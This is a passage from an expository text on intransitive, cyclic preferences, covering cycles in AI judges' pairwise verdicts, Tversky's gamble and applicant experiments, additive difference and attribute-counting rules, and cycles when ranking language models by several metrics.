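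Repeating the comparisons would be a more direct test. If the error rate is constant and there are no ties, GPT-5.2 would produce cycles on 5.0% of questions by misjudging about 1.7% of pairs. If those mistakes are random, asking about each pair twice should give different verdicts on about 3% of pairs. Taking the majority of three verdicts per pair should reduce the share of questions with a cycle from 5.0% to about 0.3%. If the share stayed near 5%, random error could not explain the cycles.

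The test only works if the judge's answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so it gives nearly the same answer every time. Xu and colleagues used this setting and asked for each comparison twice in each order to average out the small remaining variations. Their cycles persisted after this averaging, so most would probably have persisted after more repetition of the same kind. But at temperature zero, the model can repeat an accidental error every time. Rewording the prompt, rather than repeating it, might reveal such errors.

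A low rate of cycles also doesn't mean that a judge is usually right. Under one of the prompts that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested, the model Qwen3-32B picked the good answer over a worse one 85.7% of the time, excluding ties. If it made independent mistakes 14.3% of the time on all six pairs, about a third of questions would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. Ties account for part of the gap, and mistakes between neighbouring answers in a ranking cause no cycles on their own. But many of the wrong verdicts probably form a consistent but wrong ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat such consistent bias as separate from random error.

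The rate of cycles also depends on the prompt. Across four prompts, Qwen3-32B produced cycles on 2.3% to 6.7% of questions. The prompt with the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that a cautious prompt leads to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts that can form cycles.

Some prompts may encourage cycles that are not mistakes. The prompt with the 6.7% rate instructs the judge to choose the more accurate answer if only one of the two has significant factual errors, and otherwise to weigh five criteria. This rule gives a ranking if the judge first decides for each answer separately whether its errors are significant. But if the judge instead decides whether the difference in accuracy between the answers is significant, it follows a rule like the kettle buyer's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging by several criteria can produce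 genuine cycles, and that their method may then remove valid preferences.

They also take a training experiment as confirmation that cycles come from uncertainty. They trained a model on the judge's verdicts and compared it with other models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions. It scored 52.9% when they removed the conflicting verdicts and 51.0% when a simpler method reversed verdicts to break the cycles. However, each score varied by about one point between training runs, and reversing verdicts would also lower the score if those verdicts expressed genuine preferences.

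### Ranking households and patients

Pokharel and colleagues tested AI judges on decisions with more serious consequences. They asked three small open models to decide which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The households came from records in St. Louis and were grouped into 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The 500 patients came from a hospital in Boston.

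Each model judged a random 40% of the pairs in each group, with the two cases in random order. Llama produced the fewest cycles in every group, between 1.8% and 3.4% of triples. Qwen had the highest rate, 5.2% for families. Some mistakes were slips in which a model named one case as its decision and then argued for the other. Pokharel and colleagues used a second language model to determine the intended decision, which may have introduced further errors.

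As the number of cases grew, the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same, but the sampling method would have produced that result with any judge, as the last section explained. The size of the share is more informative, though it doesn't rule out the Bradley–Terry model. If each of the 698 families had double the weight of the next, Bradley–Terry would predict only about 700 cyclic triples out of 56 million. Qwen's rate corresponds to almost three million. But if the families are evenly spaced within a range of about eight units on the Bradley–Terry scale, Bradley–Terry predicts Qwen's 5.2%, because neighbouring families are then so similar that the judge chooses between them almost at random.

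Such crowding is plausible in these data. About 60% of the families fall in the middle band of vulnerability on the standard questionnaire, and 55% of the patients share one of the five urgency levels, so a new family or patient is likely to resemble many others. A better test would be to check which triples form cycles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, few cycles should include two cases that are far apart, such as a patient in cardiac arrest and one with a sprained ankle, so crowding could not explain such cycles if they were common.

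Pokharel and colleagues also ran the procedure twice with different random pairs and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. In their simulations of the Bradley–Terry model, judges with fewer cycles gave more stable rankings for the same number of cases. For families, Qwen had more cycles than Llama but a more stable ranking (a tau of 0.93 against 0.88). This would make sense if many of Qwen's cycles came from consistent tendencies rather than random errors. The evidence is thin, though, because for young people and emergency patients Qwen's tau was higher by less than 0.003.

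### Removing cycles from training data

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts can pass the judge's cycles on to it. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by filtering the verdicts first. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 models in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as tied if the verdict changed with the order. The researchers then looked for groups of three or more answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other.

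Within each such group, the filter ranks the answers by their number of wins and keeps only the verdicts that agree with this ranking. It removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained one copy of the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B on the filtered verdicts and another on the full set, and had both judge answers from seven other models. On average, 50.5% of the answers belonged to a cyclic group when judged by the copy trained on filtered verdicts, compared with 64.3% when judged by the other copy. Removing a random 20% of the data instead had little effect.

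These percentages are so high partly because of how Yu and colleagues treat ties. If a judge has a clear ranking of seven answers but can't tell adjacent ones apart and calls them tied, the ties connect all seven in a chain. 100% of the answers then count as part of a cyclic group, even though the judge never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Besides cycles, the filter removes contradictions caused by the order of the answers. If a verdict changed when the answers were swapped, at least one of the two versions must disagree with the final ranking, and the filter discards it. The model trained on the filtered data may have improved partly because it saw fewer examples of position bias.

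Yu and colleagues describe two situations in which a judge is likely to produce cycles. In one, the answers are so similar that the judge can't reliably distinguish them, and removing such verdicts loses little. In the other, each answer is best on a different criterion, and the judge picks whichever of the two is better on more criteria. The filter removes these verdicts too, even though the judge applied a definite rule correctly. A model trained on the remaining verdicts has fewer examples from which to learn that the answers have different strengths.

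The filter's effect on a cycle of three depends on its design. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer is shown first. Each answer has one win, so Yu and colleagues' filter treats all three as tied and discards every verdict. The method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues removes one verdict, for example C over A. It then gives A the highest reward and C the lowest, although the original verdicts favoured no answer overall. Without the filter, all three would have received the same reward.

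Filtering barely increased the judge's agreement with people. Yu and colleagues compared both copies of the smaller model with human verdicts on about 650 questions. Agreement rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, while the share of answers in cyclic groups fell by almost 14 percentage points.

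## Tversky's gambles and choice by thresholds

The kettle buyer's choices form a cycle even though none of them is a mistake. Tversky wanted to know whether real people choose this way. Earlier researchers had looked for cyclic preferences and found none that random error couldn't explain, but most had asked only a few questions about many options. Tversky instead started from a rule that produces cycles, designed five gambles that would reveal them, and asked people about those five repeatedly.

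### One rule, ten choices

Each gamble pays a prize with a certain probability and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose a person compares the chances of winning first. If they differ by more than 2/24, she takes the gamble with the better chance. Otherwise she treats the chances as equal and takes the bigger prize. This is the same kind of rule as the kettle buyer's, and it is called a lexicographic semiorder. It settles all ten pairs:

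- Gambles one step apart differ in chance by 1/24, so the prize decides. She takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E.
- Gambles two steps apart differ by 2/24, which is still not enough. She takes A over C, B over D and C over E.
- Gambles three steps apart differ by 3/24, so the chance decides. She takes D over A and E over B.
- A and E differ by 4/24, and she takes E.

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A. She applied the rule correctly every time, so error did not cause the cycle. Each gamble wins two comparisons and loses two, which gives five circular triads. This is the most that five options allow, so her coefficient of consistency is 0.

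With a threshold of 3/24, only A and E differ enough for the chance of winning to decide, and the number of circular triads drops to three. The choices then match those of the teacher who compared five essays and made one mistake, marking E over A. A threshold of 1/24 also gives three circular triads. With a threshold of 4/24 or more, the prize decides every pair, and the choices follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

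A plain lexicographic rule has no threshold and never produces a cycle. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, illustrate it with alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If one word comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first also comes before the third, because its letter is earlier in the alphabet at the first position where the three words are not all alike. No two of Tversky's gambles have the same chance of winning, so a plain rule that compares chances first ranks them E, D, C, B, A, and the prize never matters.

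The threshold makes cycles possible because closeness isn't transitive. A's chance is close to C's and C's is close to E's, but A's is not close to E's. Cycles also require the person to judge closeness separately for each pair. If she first labelled the chances of A, B and C "low" and those of D and E "high", and then compared labels before prizes, she would rank the gambles D, E, A, B, C, with no cycle.

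### What eight students chose

Tversky expected only some people to follow the threshold rule, so he first looked for them. In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. He invited back those who usually took the bigger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took E over A. Eight students qualified. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would qualify 5 times in 32, so about three of the 18 would have qualified by guessing.

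This selection doesn't bias the test of any one student, because the main experiment collected new choices. But it makes the eight students a poor guide to how common such people are.

The eight students attended one session a week for five weeks. In each session they chose four times between the gambles in each pair, making 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in pairs of five other gambles as decoys, to make it harder for students to remember and repeat their earlier answers. Each gamble appeared on its own card, with the prize in figures and the chance of winning shown as the black part of a disc. Without numbers for the chances, students could not calculate average payouts, and small differences in chance were harder to judge than differences in prize. The students also played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

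The table gives the percentage of occasions on which three of the students took the gamble with the bigger prize.

| Pair | Steps apart | Student 4 | Student 1 | Student 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| B, C | 1 | 65 | 85 | 80 |
| C, D | 1 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| D, E | 1 | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| A, C | 2 | 45 | 70 | 90 |
| B, D | 2 | 35 | 65 | 75 |
| C, E | 2 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| A, D | 3 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
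| B, E | 3 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| A, E | 4 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

All three students switched from the bigger prize to the better chance as the gambles got further apart. Student 4 switched after one step, student 1 after two and student 6 after three. If we count only which gamble each student chose more often from each pair, student 1's ten choices are exactly those of the rule with a threshold of 2/24, and student 6's are those of the teacher with one mistake. But student 6 took E over A on 16 of 20 occasions. Some other figures, such as student 1's 45% for A and D, are too close to 50% to show a preference.

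Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction that Tversky had predicted. Researchers dispute how many of these violations could be due to chance. Tversky's own test ruled out chance for five students, but Iverson and Falmagne found an error in it in 1985, and their corrected test ruled out chance for only one. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that more accurate methods developed since then rule out chance for three.

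Students 1, 3 and 6 each chose A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E and E over A at least 15 times out of 20 for each pair. If the repeated choices were independent, someone with no preference on one of these pairs, or with the opposite preference, would reach 15 on that pair at most 2.1% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that rankings that change from one occasion to the next could explain most of the eight students' records.

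A fixed ranking with random errors fits these three students badly. Take student 6's percentages for A, C and E, and suppose that we draw one choice from each pair. The probability of a cycle in either direction is

0.90 × 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.475.

Strong stochastic transitivity allows at most 25%, and Rubinstein and Segal's model about 30%.

Tversky then changed the spacing of the gambles to see whether the choices would change. He gave 36 other students the preliminary test with three sets of gambles. On the original set, 13 met his criterion. When he doubled the steps in chance, making them harder to ignore, 6 did. When he instead cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10, 8 did. If the students had chosen by tossing a coin, between 5 and 6 would have met the criterion in each set, so only the original spacing clearly produced the pattern.

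### Choosing applicants for a college

In the second experiment, Tversky fitted the options to each person's threshold. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The more able applicants had lower ranks on the other two attributes. He told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These instructions almost suggest the threshold rule, so the experiment is weak evidence that people adopt it unprompted.

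The students first compared ten applicants in all 45 pairs. Fifteen of them mostly chose the more able applicant when the gap in ability was large and the other applicant when it was small. Tversky estimated each of these students' thresholds as the gap that best separated the two kinds of choice. He then made up five new applicants so that those adjacent in ability differed by less than the student's threshold, while the most and least able differed by more.

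About two weeks later, each student compared every pair of new applicants three times, again with decoys. They chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours in ability, but the more able one in 43 of 45 choices between the most and least able. In all, 30.7% of the triples were cyclic, compared with 19.9% predicted by the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30.2% by the threshold rule. One student always chose the more able applicant and produced no cycles.

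None of the students had noticed their cycles, and a few denied that they could have produced any. One student saw the record and attributed the cycles to a mistake. After Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky suggests why people might not notice such cycles in daily life. A shopper starts with a car for $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each of which seems worth its small extra cost. The car costs $2,593 with all the accessories, and the shopper may then prefer the plain one. But people seldom return to an option they have passed over, so they may never make the last comparison, which would close the cycle.

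Tversky doubted that such choices are necessarily irrational. The rule saves effort and may usually lead to a good choice. He had designed his options to expose its weakness.

### Adding up the differences

A threshold rule disregards part of the information. Tversky also proposed a more general rule that can use all of it. A person compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, and adds these up. Under this additive difference rule, the person prefers X to Y if

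φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

Here x₁ and y₁ are the values the person places on the first attribute of X and Y. The difference function φ₁ determines how much a difference between these values counts. Larger differences count for more, and φ(−d) = −φ(d), so X's advantage over Y equals Y's disadvantage against X. The threshold rule is an extreme case in which a difference function stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

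If every difference function is linear, φᵢ(d) = tᵢd, the sum can be rearranged as

(t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ) − (t₁y₁ + … + tₙyₙ).

This is a score for X minus a score for Y, so the rule can't produce a cycle.

A curved function can produce a preference cycle even though no difference is ignored. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example for Tversky's gambles. When two gambles are d steps apart, the advantage in prize counts as d and the advantage in chance as 0.4d².

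| Steps apart | Advantage in prize | Advantage in chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | bigger prize |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | bigger prize |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | better chance |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | better chance |

This rule produces the same ten choices as the threshold of 2/24, so a record of which gamble wins each pair can't show whether a person ignores small differences in chance or gives them little weight.

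With two attributes, the cycles disappear if both have the same difference function, apart from a change of unit. If a person squares both differences, for example, they still choose the option with the larger advantage, because squaring doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger. With three attributes, even a shared function can produce cycles. Suppose a tenant rates three flats on each attribute, with marks out of ten, and squares each difference, keeping its sign.

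| Flat | Light | Quiet | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 10 |

- X against Y: 1² + 5² − 5² = +1, so the tenant prefers X.
- Y against Z: 5² + 1² − 5² = +1, so the tenant prefers Y.
- X against Z: 6² + 6² − 10² = −28, so the tenant prefers Z.

In the first two comparisons, the disadvantage in space is 5 and counts as 25. Between X and Z it is 10 and counts as 100, twice as much as the two smaller disadvantages together. The advantages in light and quiet also grow, but by less.

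Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, only linear functions rule out such cycles. His proof uses exact trade-offs, in which advantages and disadvantages cancel and the options tie. If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, transitivity requires X to tie with Z, so adding two exact trade-offs must give another.

This already forces the attributes to share one difference function once we choose suitable units. An advantage of p in light then offsets a disadvantage of p in space, and an advantage of q in quiet offsets a disadvantage of q in space. Adding these two trade-offs, advantages of p and q together must offset a disadvantage of p + q, so

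φ(p) + φ(q) = φ(p + q).

The only continuous functions with this property are linear. Squaring doesn't have it, because advantages of 3 and 4 offset a disadvantage of 5 instead of 7. Anyone who adds up differences on three or more attributes with a curved function will therefore have cyclic preferences over some set of options, though those options may be hard to find without knowing the function.

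Tversky expected the way options are presented to influence which method people use. If election candidates present their whole programmes in turn, voters are more likely to form an overall opinion of each. If the candidates debate one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them issue by issue. He thought comparing within an attribute was often easier, because both values are in the same units.

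### How many people choose this way

Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to a much larger group, without preselecting participants. In their first experiment, 417 students saw the chances of winning as percentages. Another 327 saw the same chances with prizes a hundred times as large. Everyone chose between the gambles in each pair twice. In both groups, the majority took the gamble with the better chance on all ten pairs.

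A person with a threshold of 2/24 or 3/24 would choose A over C, C over E, and E over A, which is a cycle. Only 5 of the 417 students made these choices both times, and another 5 repeated the opposite cycle, while 220 ranked the three gambles E, C, A both times. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used the repeated choices to estimate error rates and concluded that about 5% of this group had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles. The estimate was 1% in the group with larger prizes.

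These estimates miss people like Tversky's student 4, because a threshold of 1/24 gives no cycle among A, C and E. But the researchers also found 5 students in the first group and 10 in the second who chose by prize on all four neighbouring pairs and still took E over A. Every threshold that produces a cycle gives this pattern.

The second experiment showed the chances as pie charts, which were closer to Tversky's discs, and half of the participants also saw the percentages. With pie charts alone, an estimated 5.8% had cyclic preferences, almost all in Tversky's direction. With percentages added, the estimate was below 2%. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that similar slices look the same. Someone who mistakes the slices for equal will choose the gamble with the bigger prize, even if they value each gamble separately.

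This can't explain every case. Ranyard and colleagues recount that when Ranyard replaced the discs with numbers in 1977, two of his eight participants still said they switched between chance and prize depending on how close the chances were, and their choices formed cycles.

*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tried new gambles: a 70% chance of $100, a 78% chance of $50 and an 85% chance of $25. Psychologists had proposed a version of the threshold rule, the priority heuristic, to describe how most people choose. It treats chances as equal if they differ by less than ten percentage points, so it predicts a cycle here. Of 266 students, 18 produced the cycle on this set and 9 on a nearly identical one, but nobody produced it on both.

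This is strong evidence against a fixed threshold of ten points, but the gambles were poorly suited to testing milder versions of the rule. Their average payouts are $70, $39 and $21.25, so completing the cycle means giving up more than two thirds of the average payout for 15 extra percentage points. Tversky's gambles had much more similar payouts. Birnbaum acknowledges that a test of transitivity depends on the thresholds assumed when designing it.

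Tversky's other experiments test threshold rules without relying on cycles. In one, 91% of students preferred a safe gamble to a risky one. When he raised only the risky gamble's top prize, or only the chance of winning it, more than 80% still preferred the safe gamble. When he raised both, only 35% did. Someone who decides on one attribute at a time should not respond this way, because if neither change is enough to switch their choice by itself, both together should not be enough either.

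Another experiment counts against the additive difference rule. Students chose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20, with the same chance of the higher prize in both. A person who compares attribute by attribute should ignore that chance, since it doesn't differ between the gambles. But as that chance rose from 1% to 99%, the share who took the safer gamble fell from 83% to 17%. Most people, then, seem to combine chances and prizes within each gamble before comparing. However, these gambles always pay something, and people may choose differently between Tversky's gambles, which have only one prize each.

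Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's experiment and six replications, and reached a more favourable verdict on his ideas. For each person, they fitted a simple version of the additive difference rule, in which the preference for the bigger prize rises or falls steadily with the number of steps between gambles. The best-fitting model predicted cycles for about a third of participants. A transitive model also fitted about a third of these cases well, so roughly one person in five showed clear evidence of cyclic preferences. In the studies with complete data, about another quarter of participants were best described as having the same tendency on every pair, mostly by choosing on a single attribute.

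Both estimates, one in five and one in twenty, make people with cyclic preferences a minority, and the gap between them partly reflects different methods. In most of the replications, participants faced each pair between 8 and 20 times and played some choices for real money, whereas Birnbaum and Gutierrez presented each pair twice and used hypothetical prizes. Ranyard and colleagues also count someone as having cyclic preferences if the fitted line crosses one half anywhere between one and four steps. Someone who takes the bigger prize 60% of the time on close pairs and 45% on distant ones can therefore count, although their true rate on distant pairs may be 50%.

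In their 2024 paper, Ranyard and colleagues used Tversky's data and four replications to compare the two explanations of these cycles. In one model, people ignored differences below a threshold, and in the other they weighed advantages against disadvantages, so their preferences changed gradually with distance. For about 20% of all participants, the second model was consistent with cyclic preferences and fitted clearly better than the first. Some people who seem to ignore small differences are therefore probably weighing them. This matters for prospect theory, an influential account of decisions under risk. The theory can include the neglect of small differences as a preliminary simplification, but not the weighing of differences between gambles, because it assigns each gamble its own value.

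### Cycles that return

These cycles matter to a learner mainly because they recur in the same person and in the same direction. The students whom Tversky selected for one pattern of choices mostly showed it again over the following five weeks. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer reduces cycles that come from random errors, but it makes these cycles more common. For student 6 and gambles A, C and E, taking the majority of five answers per pair raises the cycle rate from 47.5% to about 71%.

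The cycles can also mislead a learner that looks for the best option through a series of comparisons. Suppose that a person follows the rule with a threshold of 2/24. If the learner compares A with B, then the winner with C, D and E in turn, the final winner is D. If it starts with E and D and works back to A, the final winner is A. Repeating the comparisons in the same order wouldn't reveal the problem, because each order would produce the same winner every time.

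A learner that records only which options a person chose cannot predict which other options will form a cycle. If it also records the chances and prizes, it can estimate where the person switches from one attribute to the other, and predict cycles among gambles the person has never seen. Tversky did this by hand in the college experiment, where he used choices among ten applicants to design five new ones that would produce cycles.

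## Choosing by counting attributes

The people in Tversky's experiments ignored small differences or gave them little weight. A person can instead give every difference the same weight, whatever its size, and so prefer whichever option is better on more attributes. A flat that is cheaper and brighter then beats one that is closer to work by two attributes to one, even if it is only slightly cheaper and much further away.

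Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, give a formal definition. Each attribute favours X, favours Y or favours neither, and the person prefers X to Y if

number of attributes favouring X > number of attributes favouring Y.

Choosing by counting attributes is a special case of the additive difference rule, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*. The difference function equals 1 for any advantage, −1 for any disadvantage and 0 when the options are equal on an attribute.

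### How counting produces a cycle

In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi describes a person who compares three universities on three criteria. From best to worst, the person ranks them A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on external impact. The three friends choosing a restaurant had the same three rankings, but here one person holds all three, one for each criterion. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one, so counting criteria gives the same cycle.

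With only two attributes, the rule can't produce a cycle. An option wins only if it is better on one attribute and at least as good on the other, and otherwise the two options tie. With three attributes and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) give a cycle. Adding options makes cycles much more common. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond Arrow* that three random rankings of nine options give a cycle about 86% of the time.

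Requiring a larger margin doesn't prevent cycles either. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that even a rule requiring an option to be better on eleven of twelve attributes can produce one. Suppose twelve options are numbered clockwise around a circle, and each attribute ranks them in that order but starts from a different option. Option 1 then ranks above option 2 on every attribute except the one that starts from option 2, where option 1 comes last. By the same reasoning, each option beats the next by eleven to one, and option 12 beats option 1 by the same margin.

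### May's marriage partners

In a rather informal experiment described by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people choose this way. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
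| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The partners have the same pattern of ranks as the three universities, so counting attributes gives A over B, B over C and C over A. Seventeen students made these choices, and nobody produced the opposite cycle. If both directions had been equally likely, the chance of all 17 cycles going in the predicted direction would have been 1 in 131,072. May concluded that these students had counted attributes.

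The result rules out pure guessing, but it doesn't prove that the 17 students counted. Suppose a student cares little about wealth. B is better than C on both other attributes, so the student firmly prefers B. The other two choices set intelligence against looks, and the student may find both so difficult that they choose almost at random. This student would choose A over B and C over A about a quarter of the time, which completes May's cycle. The opposite cycle would never occur, because it requires choosing C over B.

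If all 62 students had been like this, we would expect 15 or 16 to produce the cycle and the same number to rank the partners A, B, C. May found 17 and 21, and chance could account for the difference. With only one judgment per pair, we can't distinguish a student who counts from one who can't decide. If May had asked the 17 students again, those who counted would have repeated the cycle, but only about a quarter of those who tossed a coin would have.

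Anyone who applied the counting rule correctly to these attributes would have produced a cycle, so the 45 students who did not must have used another method or made a mistake. The 21 who ranked the partners A, B, C may have looked only at intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can weigh an advantage on one attribute against a disadvantage on another, and are more inclined to do so when they notice that their choices form a cycle.

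May drew a much broader conclusion in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He argued that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations, because those preferences depend on many criteria. Seventeen students who answered each question once are weak evidence for such a general claim.

People may also count when they choose between gambles. In the earlier example of a person whose valuations vary, A was usually worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. If those values are prizes, someone who always takes the gamble that is more likely to pay more will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because they ignore how much more it pays. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles based on this paradox and reported that a cycle could be the most common pattern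 of choice. Birnbaum's reanalysis, described earlier, supported true cycles in only three of eleven sets.

### Three language models on a logic test

Developers face the same problem when they rank language models by several metrics. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the evaluation project HELM records each model's accuracy, speed and answer length on it. Gordienko and colleagues treat each metric as one vote. They give this example from the subject Formal Logic, using older models.

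| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, and conclude that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency are combined. But a subject counted if it had even one cycle, and they tested many combinations. They tried every set of three metrics from a list of six (20 sets) with every set of three models that had complete data. With 22 models there are 1,540 sets of three, which makes up to 30,800 combinations per subject. If only one combination in 10,000 were cyclic,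 the search would still find about three cycles in a subject with all 22 models.

Their main analysis, which used 83 sets of three to nine models, better indicates how often someone comparing particular models would encounter a cycle. When the metrics were accuracy, time and length, counting gave a cycle in 19% of cases. Many of these cases involved more than three models, which gives more chances for a cycle, since a set of nine models contains 84 sets of three. For sets of exactly three models, the published figures imply a cycle in about 8% of cases, far below 51 in 57 but above the 5.6% for random rankings.

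The choice of metrics has a large effect on how often cycles appear. HELM scores accuracy in several slightly different ways, and when Gordienko and colleagues combined two of these scores with either time or length, cycles almost disappeared. The two accuracy scores usually agreed, and when they did, they decided the comparison regardless of the third metric. Anyone who counts attributes therefore has to decide which ones are separate, because listing nearly the same attribute twice doubles its weight.

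### What counting leaves out

The rule counts the metrics on which each model is better and ignores the size of the differences. It ranks GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on Formal Logic because GPT-3.5 is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes (about a sixth of a letter) shorter, even though GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate.

Giving some metrics more votes doesn't solve this. In the Formal Logic cycle, each model beats the next on two metrics and loses to it on the third. If every metric has fewer votes than the other two combined, all three results stay the same and the cycle remains. If one metric has more votes than the other two combined, it alone determines every result. If it has exactly as many, one of the three comparisons becomes a tie.

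We can remove the cycle by using the sizes of the differences. On each metric, the best of the three models gets 1 point, the worst gets 0, and the other gets points in proportion to where its value falls between them. For example, GPT-4 gets 0.83 points for length because its average of 1.17 bytes is 83% of the way from the worst value, 2.00, to the best, 1.00. We then multiply the points by a weight for each metric and add them up for each model.

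| Weights for accuracy, time, length | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 1.47 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Qwen1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.83 | 1.72 | 1.47 | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1.83 | 2.36 | 1.94 | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2.66 | 2.36 | 2.94 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

Every row gives a ranking, because each model now has a single score. But each of the three models comes first in at least one row and last in another. Even equal weights are a judgment about value. In the first row, 25 percentage points of accuracy are worth the same as 0.17 seconds or one byte, because these are the gaps between the best and worst models. Few users would agree. The data can't supply better weights, since they show how much faster a model is but not how much the user values that speed.

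Averaging each model's ranks avoids choosing a scale for each metric. It gives the same order as the Borda score, an option's average rate of winning against all the others. On Formal Logic it produces a three-way tie, since each model comes first, second and third once. In larger sets, the order of two models can depend on a third. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from High School World History, where adding Llama-2 to a set of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on time. Counting metrics for each pair avoids this, because other models don't affect the comparison.

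Counting is also sensitive to small measurement errors. A tiny difference counts as a full vote, so a slight change in a model's speed can reverse a result. Gordienko and colleagues tested this on the 3,825 cases in which accuracy, time and length gave a ranking. Changing the models' times by up to 5% could alter the ranking in 19% of cases, and changing them by up to 10% could alter it in 33%.

### Rankings that cannot produce a cycle

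Some combinations of rankings, such as single-peaked ones, never lead to a cycle. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that every ranking falls on both sides of its own best point. Gordienko and colleagues find an example in the subject Human Aging, with two versions of GPT-4.

| Model, in order along the line | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
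| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 seconds | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 seconds | 1.000 byte |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 seconds | 1.013 bytes |

Accuracy gets worse from the top of the table to the bottom, while time gets better. Length is best in the middle and gets worse in both directions. A different model is best on each metric, but counting still gives the ranking GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106.

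The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the number of rankings is odd and they are all single-peaked along the same line. The proof relies on the fact that if option Y lies between X and Z on the line, no attribute can rank Y last of the three. Its ranking would otherwise fall towards Y and rise again on the other side.

Suppose there were a cycle. Y would have to lose to one of the others, say X, so most attributes would rank X above Y. Those attributes don't rank Y last, so they must also rank Y above Z, and therefore X above Z. X would then beat Z, but the cycle requires X to lose to Z. The same argument works if Y loses to Z instead. This rules out cycles of three options, and longer cycles can't occur without a cycle of three.

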